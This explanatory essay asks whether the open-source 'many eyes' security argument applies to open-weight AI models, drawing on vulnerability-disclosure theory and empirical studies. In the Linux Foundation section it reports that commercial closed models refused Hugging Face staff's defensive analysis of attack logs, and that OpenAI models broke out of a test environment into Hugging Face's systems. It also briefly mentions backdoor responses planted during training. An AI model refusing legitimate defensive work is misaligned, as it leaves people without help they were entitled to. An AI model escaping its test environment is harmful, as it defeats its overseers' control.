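# The many-eyes argument from open-source software security, applied to AI models

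## What is the many-eyes argument, and how is it applied to AI models?

The many-eyes argument is that releasing a system publicly makes it safer, because many independent people can then find its flaws and get them fixed. Programmers first made the argument about open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. AI companies and some security officials now make it about AI models that anyone can download, and in 2026 it became part of a dispute in Washington over whether to restrict such models.

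The classic statement of the many-eyes argument is in Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay on why Linux worked. Linux is a free operating system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991 and that several thousand part-time programmers built over the internet. Raymond, like most programmers then, had believed that software of that size needed a small expert team that worked out of sight and released rarely. Torvalds instead released new versions constantly, at times more than once a day, and treated his users as fellow developers. Raymond's eighth lesson from this, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, is that with enough testers and co-developers "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". His much better-known short version, which he named Linus's law, is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

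Both forms concern bugs in general, such as crashes and lost mail. The chapter doesn't discuss attackers who exploit bugs to harm a program's users, and Raymond's evidence is that Linux rarely crashed and ran for months or years without a restart. The slides for NYU's *CSCI-UA 480.10*, a course on open-source development, reproduce a security maxim from the essay: "A security system is only as secure as its secret." That is advice about passwords and keys, not about how many people read the code.

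### Why more eyes should help

Raymond's first reason for the slogan concerns source code, the text that programmers write and can read. Computers run a translated version that people can barely follow, and a company that sells closed software usually ships only the translation. In a part of the essay that he added in 2000, Raymond observes that users who cannot see the source tend to report surface symptoms, leave out details of their own set-up, and rarely give a reliable way to reproduce the fault. A user who can read the source may be able to name the faulty line, or the conditions under which a variable overflows, and the developer can often write the fix after a quick look.

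A second reason is that testers don't need to coordinate with each other. Fred Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, since *n* people who must all coordinate form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Raymond's own mail program, fetchmail, had 287 people on its testers' list in November 2000, who would form 41,041 pairs. But they sent their reports to a core team, which in open-source projects typically numbers one to three, so each extra tester added little coordination work. Raymond summarized this as "debugging is parallelizable".

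The third reason is that testers use the program in different ways, so each samples a different, partly random set of the program's possible states. Skill and knowledge of the code matter most for easy bugs, but Raymond thinks that for subtle ones, many people searching at once will do better than a few more skilled people searching one after another. For example, suppose each reviewer has an independent 1 percent chance of spotting a given bug. The chance that at least one of them spots it is then 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* reviewers, or about 10 percent for ten reviewers and 95 percent for three hundred. These figures depend on the reviewers' chances being independent, and extra reviewers don't help find bugs in a dull file that all of them skip.

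Raymond's first version of Linus's law said that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and added that finding it was the harder part. Linus's law therefore contains two claims, one about finding problems and one about fixing them, and evidence for the first does not automatically support the second.

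### From bugs to attacks

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to gain access or do harm, and an exploit is a working method for doing so. An outsider who finds a vulnerability normally discloses it, telling the maintainers or sometimes the public. The maintainers then write a patch, a change that removes the flaw. Until users install the patch, anyone who knows of the flaw can attack them. Testers looking for vulnerabilities, unlike those looking for ordinary bugs, may be competing with attackers who are searching the same source code.

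By the early 2000s Linux vendors were nonetheless using Linus's law as a security claim. In 2006 a security blogger at Microsoft, Linux's largest commercial rival, quoted a white paper commissioned by the Linux company Red Hat. The paper presented a "many eyeballs" theory, which held that an operating system "will be more secure when you can inspect the code". The blogger objected that people don't necessarily inspect code just because they can. He asked readers to imagine two projects, each with 500 active users. The open one has 5 core developers and about 20 users who contribute code, and the closed one has 50 developers and 50 testers. Nobody would expect the open project to find and fix more bugs merely because it is open. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is sound, and it fits Raymond's own wording, which requires a "large enough" base of testers and developers.

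US government guidance that CyberScoop quoted in 2026 is more cautious than the white paper. It describes open-source software as "no more or less risky than other software" and says the difference is that buyers can check the code directly instead of trusting the vendor.

### What it means to release a model

A large AI model's source code is short and fairly standard. Models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to improve the model's output on a vast body of examples. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, using far less data and computing power than the original training. Developers use it to add safeguards, which make a model refuse harmful requests. Others use it to adapt a model to their own work, producing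 a derivative model.

In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James sorts models by which of three components the developer releases: the training data, the weights, and the code for preparing the data and training the model. A closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, comes with none of them, and people use it through the developer's app or online interface. An open-weight model comes with its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it, fine-tune it and examine its internals. The Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, calls a model "open source" only if it also comes with its training code and either its training data or a detailed account of them. Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, qualifies, but few others do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*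 (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the definition requires. Much of what politicians and executives call "open-source AI" is therefore open-weight.

How a model is released determines whether its developer keeps control of it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). A downloaded model runs without any such filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible, meaning that the developer cannot take the model back.

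The leading open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models of that September. He cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

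### The argument in five premises

Applied to models, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. Release brings more reviewers. People who could not examine the system before can now do so, and enough of them, with enough skill, take the trouble.
2. The reviewers find flaws before attackers profit from them. Attackers get the same access on the same day, so the defenders' side has to be quicker, or larger, or more willing to share what it learns.
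3. The flaws get fixed. Somebody has to know how to remove the flaw, and has to have the time and a reason to do it.
4. The fixes reach the people who are exposed. A patch protects only those who install it, or whose supplier installs it for them.
5. AI models resemble software in all four respects.

Raymond argued for the first and third, and for the part of the second about finding bugs. He had no attackers to consider. He also had little reason to address the fourth, because his testers were enthusiasts who got each new version as it came out.

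The first four premises depend on one another. If reviewers publish a flaw but nobody fixes it, the public may be worse off, since attackers have now read about it too. The argument also depends on a comparison with closed software and closed models. These already have reviewers paid by the company, so outsiders must find and fix enough additional flaws to outweigh whatever help the release gives attackers.

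A flaw in an AI model is behaviour that the developer did not intend, such as a bias, a safeguard that fails, or a hidden response that somebody planted during training. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, a 2024 post by Cable and Black for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides the possible harms of open models by what the deployer, the person or firm running the model, wants. The first class covers harms the deployer seeks, such as cyberattacks, and the second covers harms the deployer wants to prevent, such as those from a vulnerability in a model that a power company runs. Cable and Black expect protection to be easier in the second case because the deployer will cooperate. They cite the open-source record for this case, arguing that public study can help secure models "much as transparency strengthens the security" of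 software. For the first class, they recommend other measures and concede that malicious deployers will get around many protections. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) draws a similar line between flaws that spread quickly as people copy a model and misuse by people who bypass its safeguards.

The many-eyes argument applies most naturally to harms that the deployer does not want. But the main objection to it concerns dangerous capabilities, which are things a model does well and as built that people can use for serious harm. Such a capability is not a flaw, and a patch could not remove it from copies that other people already have.

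### Who makes the argument for AI

The best-known early version for AI is "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", a letter that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published in July 2024 with the release of the company's Llama 3.1 models. He compared open models with Linux, which had overtaken the closed versions of Unix that large companies once sold. He wrote that open models should be better at avoiding unintended harm because they are more transparent and many people can scrutinise them, and he cited the history of open-source software as support. On deliberate misuse, he argued instead that governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off bad actors with similar models. But a year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

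The argument resurfaced in July 2026 with much broader backing. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked among the most capable anywhere, and Washington began to debate restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reports that the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia used that post on 24 July to share an open letter. The original letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Google and OpenAI joined within days. By 3 August, Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them.

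Most of the letter is about economics: access for small firms, competition, and customers' control over their own systems. Late in the letter, the signatories turn to security and argue from the record of open-source software. They write that it demonstrated that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety "may depend on giving more people the ability to test and strengthen" models. If models have open weights, they argue, a broad community can "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time", whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

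That covers the first three premises fairly well, at least as assertions, but it gives much less support to the fourth. The signatories grant that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse", so a fix may not reach every copy. They also give no example of a flaw that outsiders found and fixed in an open-weight model. They support the fifth premise by analogy with software and hedge it appropriately, saying that transparency "can be" more secure and that safety "may" depend on it.

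Three days later, the Linux Foundation, which hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, made a bolder claim. *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) states that transparency "has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity" and that open source earned its place in the economy by being "observable". Jim Zemlin, the foundation's chief executive, credits open source's success to letting "everyone see, improve, and secure the technology they rely on" and thinks that AI deserves the same foundation. The foundation wants to carry over practices including shared tools, transparent review and coordinated handling of vulnerabilities. This describes open-source security better than the slogan about eyeballs, because it includes the coordination needed to fix a flaw once someone reports it. The foundation also accepts that "openness alone does not guarantee trust".

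Its one concrete AI case is good evidence for a different claim, that defenders benefit from having capable models under their own control. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the task on security grounds, so the staff used open models that they could run themselves. But nobody was reviewing an open model for flaws, and the result would have been the same if no outsider had ever reviewed the model they used.

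Newer versions of the argument cite the wide use of open-source software. *Free is good* (Secrets of OPM, 2026) argues against the idea that the safest superintelligence is one that a few companies keep locked away, and notes that as much as 90 percent of public cloud infrastructure runs on Linux. That figure shows that open code can be trustworthy enough for critical work, but not that openness is the reason, and the post opens with the claim that open source arose from ideology, not security.

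Both sides have financial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones and was preparing to list its shares, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* noted. These interests don't fully explain the companies' positions, since OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models but signed.

### A separate argument about power

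The open letter mixes the many-eyes argument with the argument that open models keep a few companies from controlling the technology. The letter's phrase "single points of failure" fits both arguments, since it can mean that one undetected flaw would affect everyone or that one firm could cut everyone off. Many advocates care more about preventing control by a few companies. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, in the MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* summarises, calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists decentralising power and enabling safety research as benefits.

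Either argument can hold if the other fails. If outsiders never find a flaw in an open-weight model, its users still have a copy that no company can withdraw, reprice or switch off. If a developer lets a thousand researchers study a model's weights on the developer's premises, the model might become much safer, but the developer would keep full control over who uses it.

The case for open AI models can move far from finding flaws, as Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026 shows. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reports that he based his case on the danger that a select few companies or governments would control advanced AI. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open-source AI matters, but objected that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit, however open they were. His objection is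 a serious reply to an argument about power, but it has little bearing on whether outsiders would find the flaws in Meta's models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the open letter on the company's behalf. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely. He wanted testing before release to settle the matter for both open and closed models.

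## When does publishing code help defenders more than attackers?

Arguments over whether to publish the workings of a security system are older than software. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) traces them to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs advised his readers to assume that the enemy knows how their cipher works, so that its security rests only on the key, a short secret that the sender and receiver can change. Applied to security systems in general, this advice is known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

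Modern encryption is designed to stay secure even when its method is public. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of RSA, an encryption method whose mathematics anyone can look up. Each user keeps only a private key secret, and cryptographers trust the method largely because it has survived vigorous public attack.

The principle is advice about design, though, and doesn't settle whether to publish code. An army can build a cipher that would stay secure if its design leaked and still keep the design secret, which leaves the enemy with more to work out. Most software also has nothing that corresponds to a key. An email program's security depends mostly on the absence of bugs that attackers can use. When attackers learn of one, users have to wait for a patch, whereas after a key leaked they could simply choose a new one.

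### Why publication might make no difference

In 2002 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proved that under certain standard assumptions, publishing a program's code helps attackers and defenders equally. These assumptions come from reliability growth theory, which engineers use to predict how often a program will fail after a given amount of testing.

If an hour of testing has a small probability *r* of revealing a particular bug, the bug survives *t* hours of testing with probability e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, which falls exponentially. But the rate at which testers find new bugs in the whole program falls much more slowly, because they find the easy bugs first and the hard ones remain. In a large program, the rate after *t* hours is about *K*/*t*, where the constant *K* is lower if the code was better to begin with, so doubling the testing time only halves the rate.

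Now suppose that access to the source code makes each hour of searching λ times as effective. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. With the code, the defenders' *t* hours do the work of λ*t* hours without it, so somebody searching without the code would now find flaws at a rate of only *K*/(λ*t*). But attackers can read the code too, and they search λ times as fast:

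λ × *K*/(λ*t*) = *K*/*t*

This is the rate they would have had if nobody could read the code.

For example, let *K* = 1 and λ = 4, and suppose that the defenders test for 10,000 hours. If neither side has the code, an attacker then needs 10,000 hours on average to find a flaw that the defenders missed. If both sides have the code, the defenders remove as many flaws as they would have in 40,000 hours without it. An attacker without the code would then need 40,000 hours on average to find a remaining flaw, but an attacker with the code works four times as fast and needs only 10,000.

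Anderson's result is about how much each hour of searching achieves, whereas Linus's law relies mostly on publication increasing the number of hours. If publication doubles the defenders' total to 20,000 hours, the attacker in the example also needs 20,000 hours, and the program is safer. If attackers also double the time they spend, they find flaws as often as before. So the many-eyes argument holds only if publication increases the defenders' effort by a larger factor than the attackers', and the theorem doesn't show whether it will.

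### What breaks the symmetry

The theorem holds when a program has many bugs, people find them independently and at random, and maintainers fix them at once. Anderson didn't think that real software meets these conditions. He compared his result to the economic theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue on average. In practice, small differences in the rules of radio-spectrum auctions brought some governments huge sums and others very little. He thought his own theorem was useful for directing attention to the departures from the ideal that matter.

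One departure comes from the timing of publication. Suppose that testers without the code have spent 10,000 hours on the program in the example, and the company then publishes the code. Attackers can now work four times as fast, but only the slower testing has thinned out the flaws, so they need 2,500 hours to find one instead of 10,000. Further public testing lengthens that search. But if defenders put in the same hours as they would have otherwise, the search stays 7,500 hours shorter than if the code had remained closed. The difference is serious in the first year but trivial after a million hours of testing.

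Publishing code helps attackers more than defenders if only the attackers read it. They then keep their fourfold advantage however long the defenders test. Anderson thought this a real danger for dull parts of a program, because volunteers generally fix the failures that irritate them. They are unlikely to study Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government might. He also gave the optimistic reply that a large enough community may include somebody willing to do almost any job.

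Keeping code closed helps defenders when a company's staff can read it and attackers can't. Anderson expected this advantage to matter little for a large commercial product, which may have tens of thousands of outside testers. They work without the code, but their total testing time soon far exceeds that of the staff.

Slow repairs also break the symmetry. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also delay installing patches, sometimes sensibly, because a patch can break a working system. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks exploited vulnerabilities that already had patches, so finding more flaws would have done little to stop those attacks.

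Some vendors have little incentive to fix flaws quickly. Anderson's team dealt with companies that kept quiet about flaws until something like television coverage forced them to act. One vendor spent its whole grace period before publication arguing about which department was to blame. With open code, an outsider can at least write the fix. Anderson also thought that open-source maintainers might take more pride in their work and listen better to complaints. But he suspected that paid staff, who are easier to coordinate, might do better once the excitement of a new project had faded.

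A program with very many rare bugs favours attackers whether or not its code is public. Anderson imagines a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours would find about a thousand bugs, but would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the attacker's.

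### Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

If most software is like Anderson's extreme case, reviewers spend their time on flaws that attackers would never have found. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla argued that finding and disclosing such flaws might do more harm than good. A public report or patch alerts attackers to the flaw, and many users take months to install the patch. If no attacker would have found the flaw independently, disclosure causes break-ins that would not otherwise have happened.

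Rescorla compared the expected harm from disclosing a flaw with that from keeping quiet. Let *C*<sub>pub</sub> be the harm that attackers do after a flaw becomes public, and *C*<sub>priv</sub> the harm they do while only a few of them know of it. Disclosure costs *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Silence costs nothing if no attacker rediscovers the flaw. If one does, it costs *C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>, because the flaw eventually becomes public anyway. If *p* is the probability of rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

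*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

Suppose public exploitation does 100 units of harm and private exploitation does 50. If *p* is 8 percent, silence leads to 12 units of harm on average and disclosure leads to 100. If *p* is 80 percent, silence leads to 120, so disclosure is better. The break-even point is a *p* of two-thirds. If users patched faster and *C*<sub>pub</sub> fell to 50, the break-even point would drop to one half. This is partly why Rescorla recommended more automatic patching.

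Rescorla thought *p* was low. In a database of known vulnerabilities, he found little evidence that years of searching had made new ones rarer, which suggests a very large pool. People searching such a pool at random would seldom find the same flaw. Even if attackers eventually found every flaw, he argued, it would be better to suffer the harm later. With future harm discounted at 3 percent a year, immediate disclosure was worthwhile only if the attackers' head start made the total harm about 12 percent worse. He doubted that it did, because heavy use of a secret flaw tends to expose it, and one estimate put the average time from discovery to disclosure at about a month.

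That last assumption is questionable. Aitel (2004), in a dispute about a different paper, pointed out that people notice a stolen chair but may not know whether somebody has hacked them. If break-ins often go unnoticed, *C*<sub>priv</sub> could be much larger than Rescorla supposed. The other half of Rescorla's argument has better support. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* finds that full disclosure makes attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets than limited disclosure does.

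An open-source project generally can't hide the fix for a vulnerability, because anyone can compare the old code with the new, whereas a company can include the fix in a routine update of closed software. Rescorla thought that looking for flaws might be worthwhile if they were fixed privately, even where finding and disclosing them wasn't. But he also mentioned persistent rumours that attackers took closed patches apart to see what they fixed, so the advantage of hiding fixes may be small.

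Ozment replied in 2005, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, that people do not find flaws at random. He examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and checked whether finders had worked independently by contacting them or reading their public reports. Of the 182 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited a finder, 14 (7.7 percent) had two or three independent finders. In one case, three people reported the same flaw within nine weeks. Ozment also studied OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, but those data concern whether its flaws were running out.

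There are good reasons to expect rediscovery, since bug hunters use similar tools and the security-critical part of a program may be small. When somebody discovers a new type of flaw or a promising new target, others start looking there too. Between August and October 2004, for instance, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in software libraries that process images. Simon (2004) made the same objection in a mailing-list thread on Rescorla's paper, saying that in his experience, his finds and other people's were correlated. Rescorla answered that the extent of rediscovery was an open question.

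Ozment's 7.7 percent rediscovery rate is not negligible, but it doesn't by itself make disclosure worthwhile. At that rate, disclosure is worthwhile only if the attackers' head start would do more than twelve times as much harm as the public attacks. The figure is probably too low, however, because it covers only the few months Microsoft usually took to prepare a patch, and Microsoft may not have credited every finder.

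Later estimates differ widely. CyberScoop reported that a Harvard study, the Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (2017), had found rediscovery rates of 15 to 20 percent a year, while a RAND study put the rate below 6 percent for about 200 zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the vendor). *Taking Stock* criticises the shortage of academic work on the question. At a constant 15 percent a year, the chance of rediscovery within five years is 56 percent. In the example above, that would favour silence if users patched slowly and disclosure if they patched quickly.

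These studies may also be counting different things. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes RAND's suggestion that people who develop exploits privately look for different vulnerabilities from those who report them. Rescorla's *p* is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, and the fact that two well-meaning people reported the same flaw to Microsoft is only indirect evidence of that chance. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) adds that the value of a report depends on whether attackers would exploit the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it.

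If people tend to find the same flaws, this both helps and hurts the many-eyes argument. Reviewers who all look in the same places find fewer flaws in total, but if attackers look there too, those flaws are more likely to be ones attackers would have found. If people instead found flaws at random, as Rescorla assumed, reviewers would find more distinct flaws, but fixing each one would be nearly worthless because attackers would be unlikely to find the same flaw.

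### Swire's model of disclosure

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, takes up the wider question of when revealing information about a defence strengthens it. Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, started from two slogans. Programmers say that there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships". In a mailing-list post announcing the paper, he concluded that both are often wrong. His model sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

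| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

Swire's 2001 draft explains why software differs from a military base using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first intruder, but if that intruder survives or has friends watching, the next one walks around it. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers can try only once, learn little from trying, or can't tell each other what they learned. Secret surveillance can still help against repeated attacks, because intruders may never notice a hidden camera.

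Secrecy protects popular software less than it protects an army. Swire imagines a program with twelve routes in, where the designer has set traps on eleven that permanently freeze the program. An attacker with a single copy would be foolish to try. A hacker with many copies can test the routes one after another, lose nothing important, and post the twelfth online. Secrecy also makes repair harder, since a vendor can't tell millions of users how to fix a flaw without attackers hearing of it, whereas army commanders know who the defenders are and can order them to make the change.

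Swire's case for open source therefore assumes that disclosure gives attackers little they didn't have, improves the design of the defence, and spreads the improvement to other users. These assumptions may be false. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that defenders can't easily estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and will make bad decisions if they guess too low. People outside the underground trade in vulnerabilities also don't know how well it spreads information. Swire agreed that how much attackers learn is often hard to estimate. This is much the same unknown as Rescorla's *p*, since both depend on what attackers would know without the disclosure.

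A company might not act on a correct estimate of whether publishing its code would help defenders more than attackers. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, observes that software makers also consider how secrecy and openness affect competition. A company may therefore choose the option that is less safe for its customers, either keeping code secret to protect its business or publishing it to attract more.

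### When many eyes should work

Publishing a program's code should make it safer if publication increases defenders' effort by a larger factor than attackers', and if defenders read the parts that attackers would choose. Early publication is better because, after years of testing without the code, releasing it suddenly lets attackers search more effectively than the testers could. The case for publication is strongest for programs that anyone can probe easily and repeatedly, because attackers would probably have found many of the same flaws without the code. Maintainers must fix flaws promptly and users must install the fixes, since a public fix also shows attackers where the flaw was.

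A web server that thousands of companies run, with paid maintainers and automatic updates, could meet all of these conditions. An old smartcard driver that volunteers ignore and owners never update would meet almost none of them, so publishing its code would mainly help attackers.

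## Does open-source software have a better security record than closed software?

Nobody has shown that open-source software is clearly more secure than closed software, or the reverse. In the best direct comparison, open-source programs did somewhat better, but it covers only 17 programs and its results could be due to chance. Studies of open-source projects alone find that vulnerabilities typically stay in the code for years, and that some projects remove them several times faster than others.

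### Why counts of vulnerabilities mislead

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 7, a closed browser, in October 2006, and Mozilla released Firefox 2, an open-source one, six days later. By the end of January 2009, the US government's National Vulnerability Database listed 74 vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7 and 167 in Firefox 2, according to *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011). Firefox may have been less secure, but people may also have looked harder for flaws in Firefox, or Mozilla may have announced flaws that Microsoft would have fixed silently. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) notes that silent fixes are more common in closed software.

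The number of published vulnerabilities depends on how many exist, how hard people look, and what they choose to report. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, point out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people examined the software, for how long, or with what skill. This is a particular problem for testing the many-eyes argument, because if the argument is right, publishing a program's code should lead people to find more flaws in it, and a high count could mean that review is working.

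Vulnerability counts also depend on the rules for counting. Most researchers use the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives publicly known vulnerabilities an identifier. In February 2024, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, took over assigning identifiers to its flaws. They decided to give one to any fix for a weakness or unexpected result. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel project has since issued about ten times as many identifiers as other organisations had before, but this does not mean the kernel became ten times less secure.

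Other projects have the opposite problem, because the CVE list leaves out many of their vulnerabilities. For *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, the open-source operating system that Ozment had studied. Just over half of them, 136, had no CVE identifier.

The same difficulty affects a more recent study of open-source packages, the ready-made components from which programmers build larger programs. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) analysed 31,267 vulnerability reports from 2017 to January 2025. Reported vulnerabilities grew by 98 percent a year, while the number of packages grew by only 25 percent. The paper interprets this as a sign of declining security, but more searching could produce the same growth. In NPM, the main collection of JavaScript packages, 49 percent of the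 reports concern packages that attackers deliberately made malicious. Such packages are a danger of open ecosystems, but they aren't bugs that reviewers overlooked.

### A comparison of seventeen programs

Because counts are unreliable, Schryen also compared how severe the published vulnerabilities were and how many the vendors had left unpatched. He chose eight open and nine closed programs, all widely used, from six categories such as browsers and operating systems. Four of the categories had one program of each kind:

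| Program | Type | Published vulnerabilities | Highly severe | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | Open | 167 | 37% | 20% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | Closed | 74 | 46% | 66% |
| Thunderbird 1 (email) | Open | 110 | 47% | 5% |
| Outlook Express 6 (email) | Closed | 23 | 39% | 65% |
| Apache 2 (web server) | Open | 80 | 19% | 26% |
| IIS 5 (web server) | Closed | 83 | 36% | 48% |
| OpenOffice 2 | Open | 19 | 63% | 21% |
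| Microsoft Office 2003 | Closed | 99 | 68% | 4% |

Firefox had more than twice as many published vulnerabilities as Internet Explorer, but fewer unpatched ones (34 against 49).

Analysts score a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Schryen took the median score for each program, then the median of those medians for each group, which was 5.7 for open programs and 6.8 for closed ones (*p* = 0.11). This *p*-value means that if openness made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11 percent of the time. The median share of highly severe vulnerabilities (7 or more) was 30.28 percent for open programs and 45.95 percent for closed ones (*p* = 0.06). Neither gap is statistically significant by the conventional threshold of *p* below 0.05.

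The second result narrowly missed statistical significance. The test compares every open program with every closed one, which makes 72 pairs. In Schryen's data, the open program had the lower share of highly severe vulnerabilities in 56 pairs, and 57 would have been significant. With so few programs, the test could have detected only a large and consistent advantage. The nonsignificant result is therefore compatible with no advantage for open source, but also with a moderate one.

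The sample is also less varied than it looks. Microsoft made six of the nine closed programs, Mozilla made two of the open ones, and two others are versions of Linux that share much of their code. Any unusual Microsoft policy would look like an effect of closed source. The severity comparison also depends on what projects report, since a project that announces many minor flaws will have a lower share of severe ones even if its software is no safer.

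Microsoft's influence is clearest in the patching results. The median share of vulnerabilities without a patch was 17.6 percent for open programs and 30.4 percent for closed ones. But the closed programs ranged from 4 to 66 percent, and both extremes were Microsoft products. Apple had left 7 percent unpatched in Mac OS X and Oracle 13 percent in its database, both lower than the median for open programs. Microsoft also fixed the worst flaws first. In Internet Explorer, the median severity was 9.3 for patched vulnerabilities and 5.0 for unpatched ones.

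Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is open. His figures support this well, at least for patching. He also noticed that no open program had a patching record as bad as the worst closed ones, and suggested that open development may prevent extreme neglect. Eight programs are too few to establish this, though it would fit Anderson's point about outsiders writing fixes.

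He also compared open projects that accept code from any volunteer (Raymond's "bazaar") with those developed by a small team (the "cathedral"). He saw no difference in how the number of known vulnerabilities grew over time. In 12 of the 17 open and closed programs, that number grew at a steady rate, as it would if the supply of flaws were very large.

The study moderately supports the premise that somebody fixes the flaws reviewers find in open-source software, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that open projects fix flaws better than companies with closed code.

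### How long vulnerabilities stay in open code

A vulnerability's lifetime runs from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. Lifetimes are a more direct test of Linus's law than vulnerability counts, because the law predicts that a large group will find almost every problem quickly.

Open projects keep a public history of every change, which usually makes it easy to find when a vulnerability was fixed. It is harder to find when the vulnerability was introduced. Software can identify the last earlier change to each line that the fix altered, but those changes may have different dates, and the last change to a line isn't always the one that made it dangerous. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of the dates. For example, if a fix leads back three times to a change made in 2012 and once to a change made in 2016, they date the vulnerability to 2013.

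They checked this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already traced. On average, the estimates were 117 days longer than the true lifetimes, which averaged 1,248 days. An estimate for a single vulnerability could easily be wrong by two years, but most of the errors cancel in a large sample. For 100 vulnerabilities, the margin of error for the average lifetime is about six months.

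More than 5,400 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects lasted an average of 1,501 days, or about four years. The average was about two years for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, nearly four for Firefox and nearly five for the Linux kernel. It was seven years for OpenSSL, the encryption library with the Heartbleed flaw discovered in 2014, and nearly nine for the network tool tcpdump. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, on which half of the vulnerabilities are gone after 1,041 days and about 22 percent of the rest disappear each year.

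These are some of the most widely used open-source programs, so vulnerabilities in them were not "shallow" in Raymond's sense. All 11 projects are open, so openness can't explain why vulnerabilities last four times as long in some as in others. Code age may explain part of the difference. Vulnerability lifetimes closely followed the average age of a project's code, and a project that often rewrites its code will have fewer old flaws.

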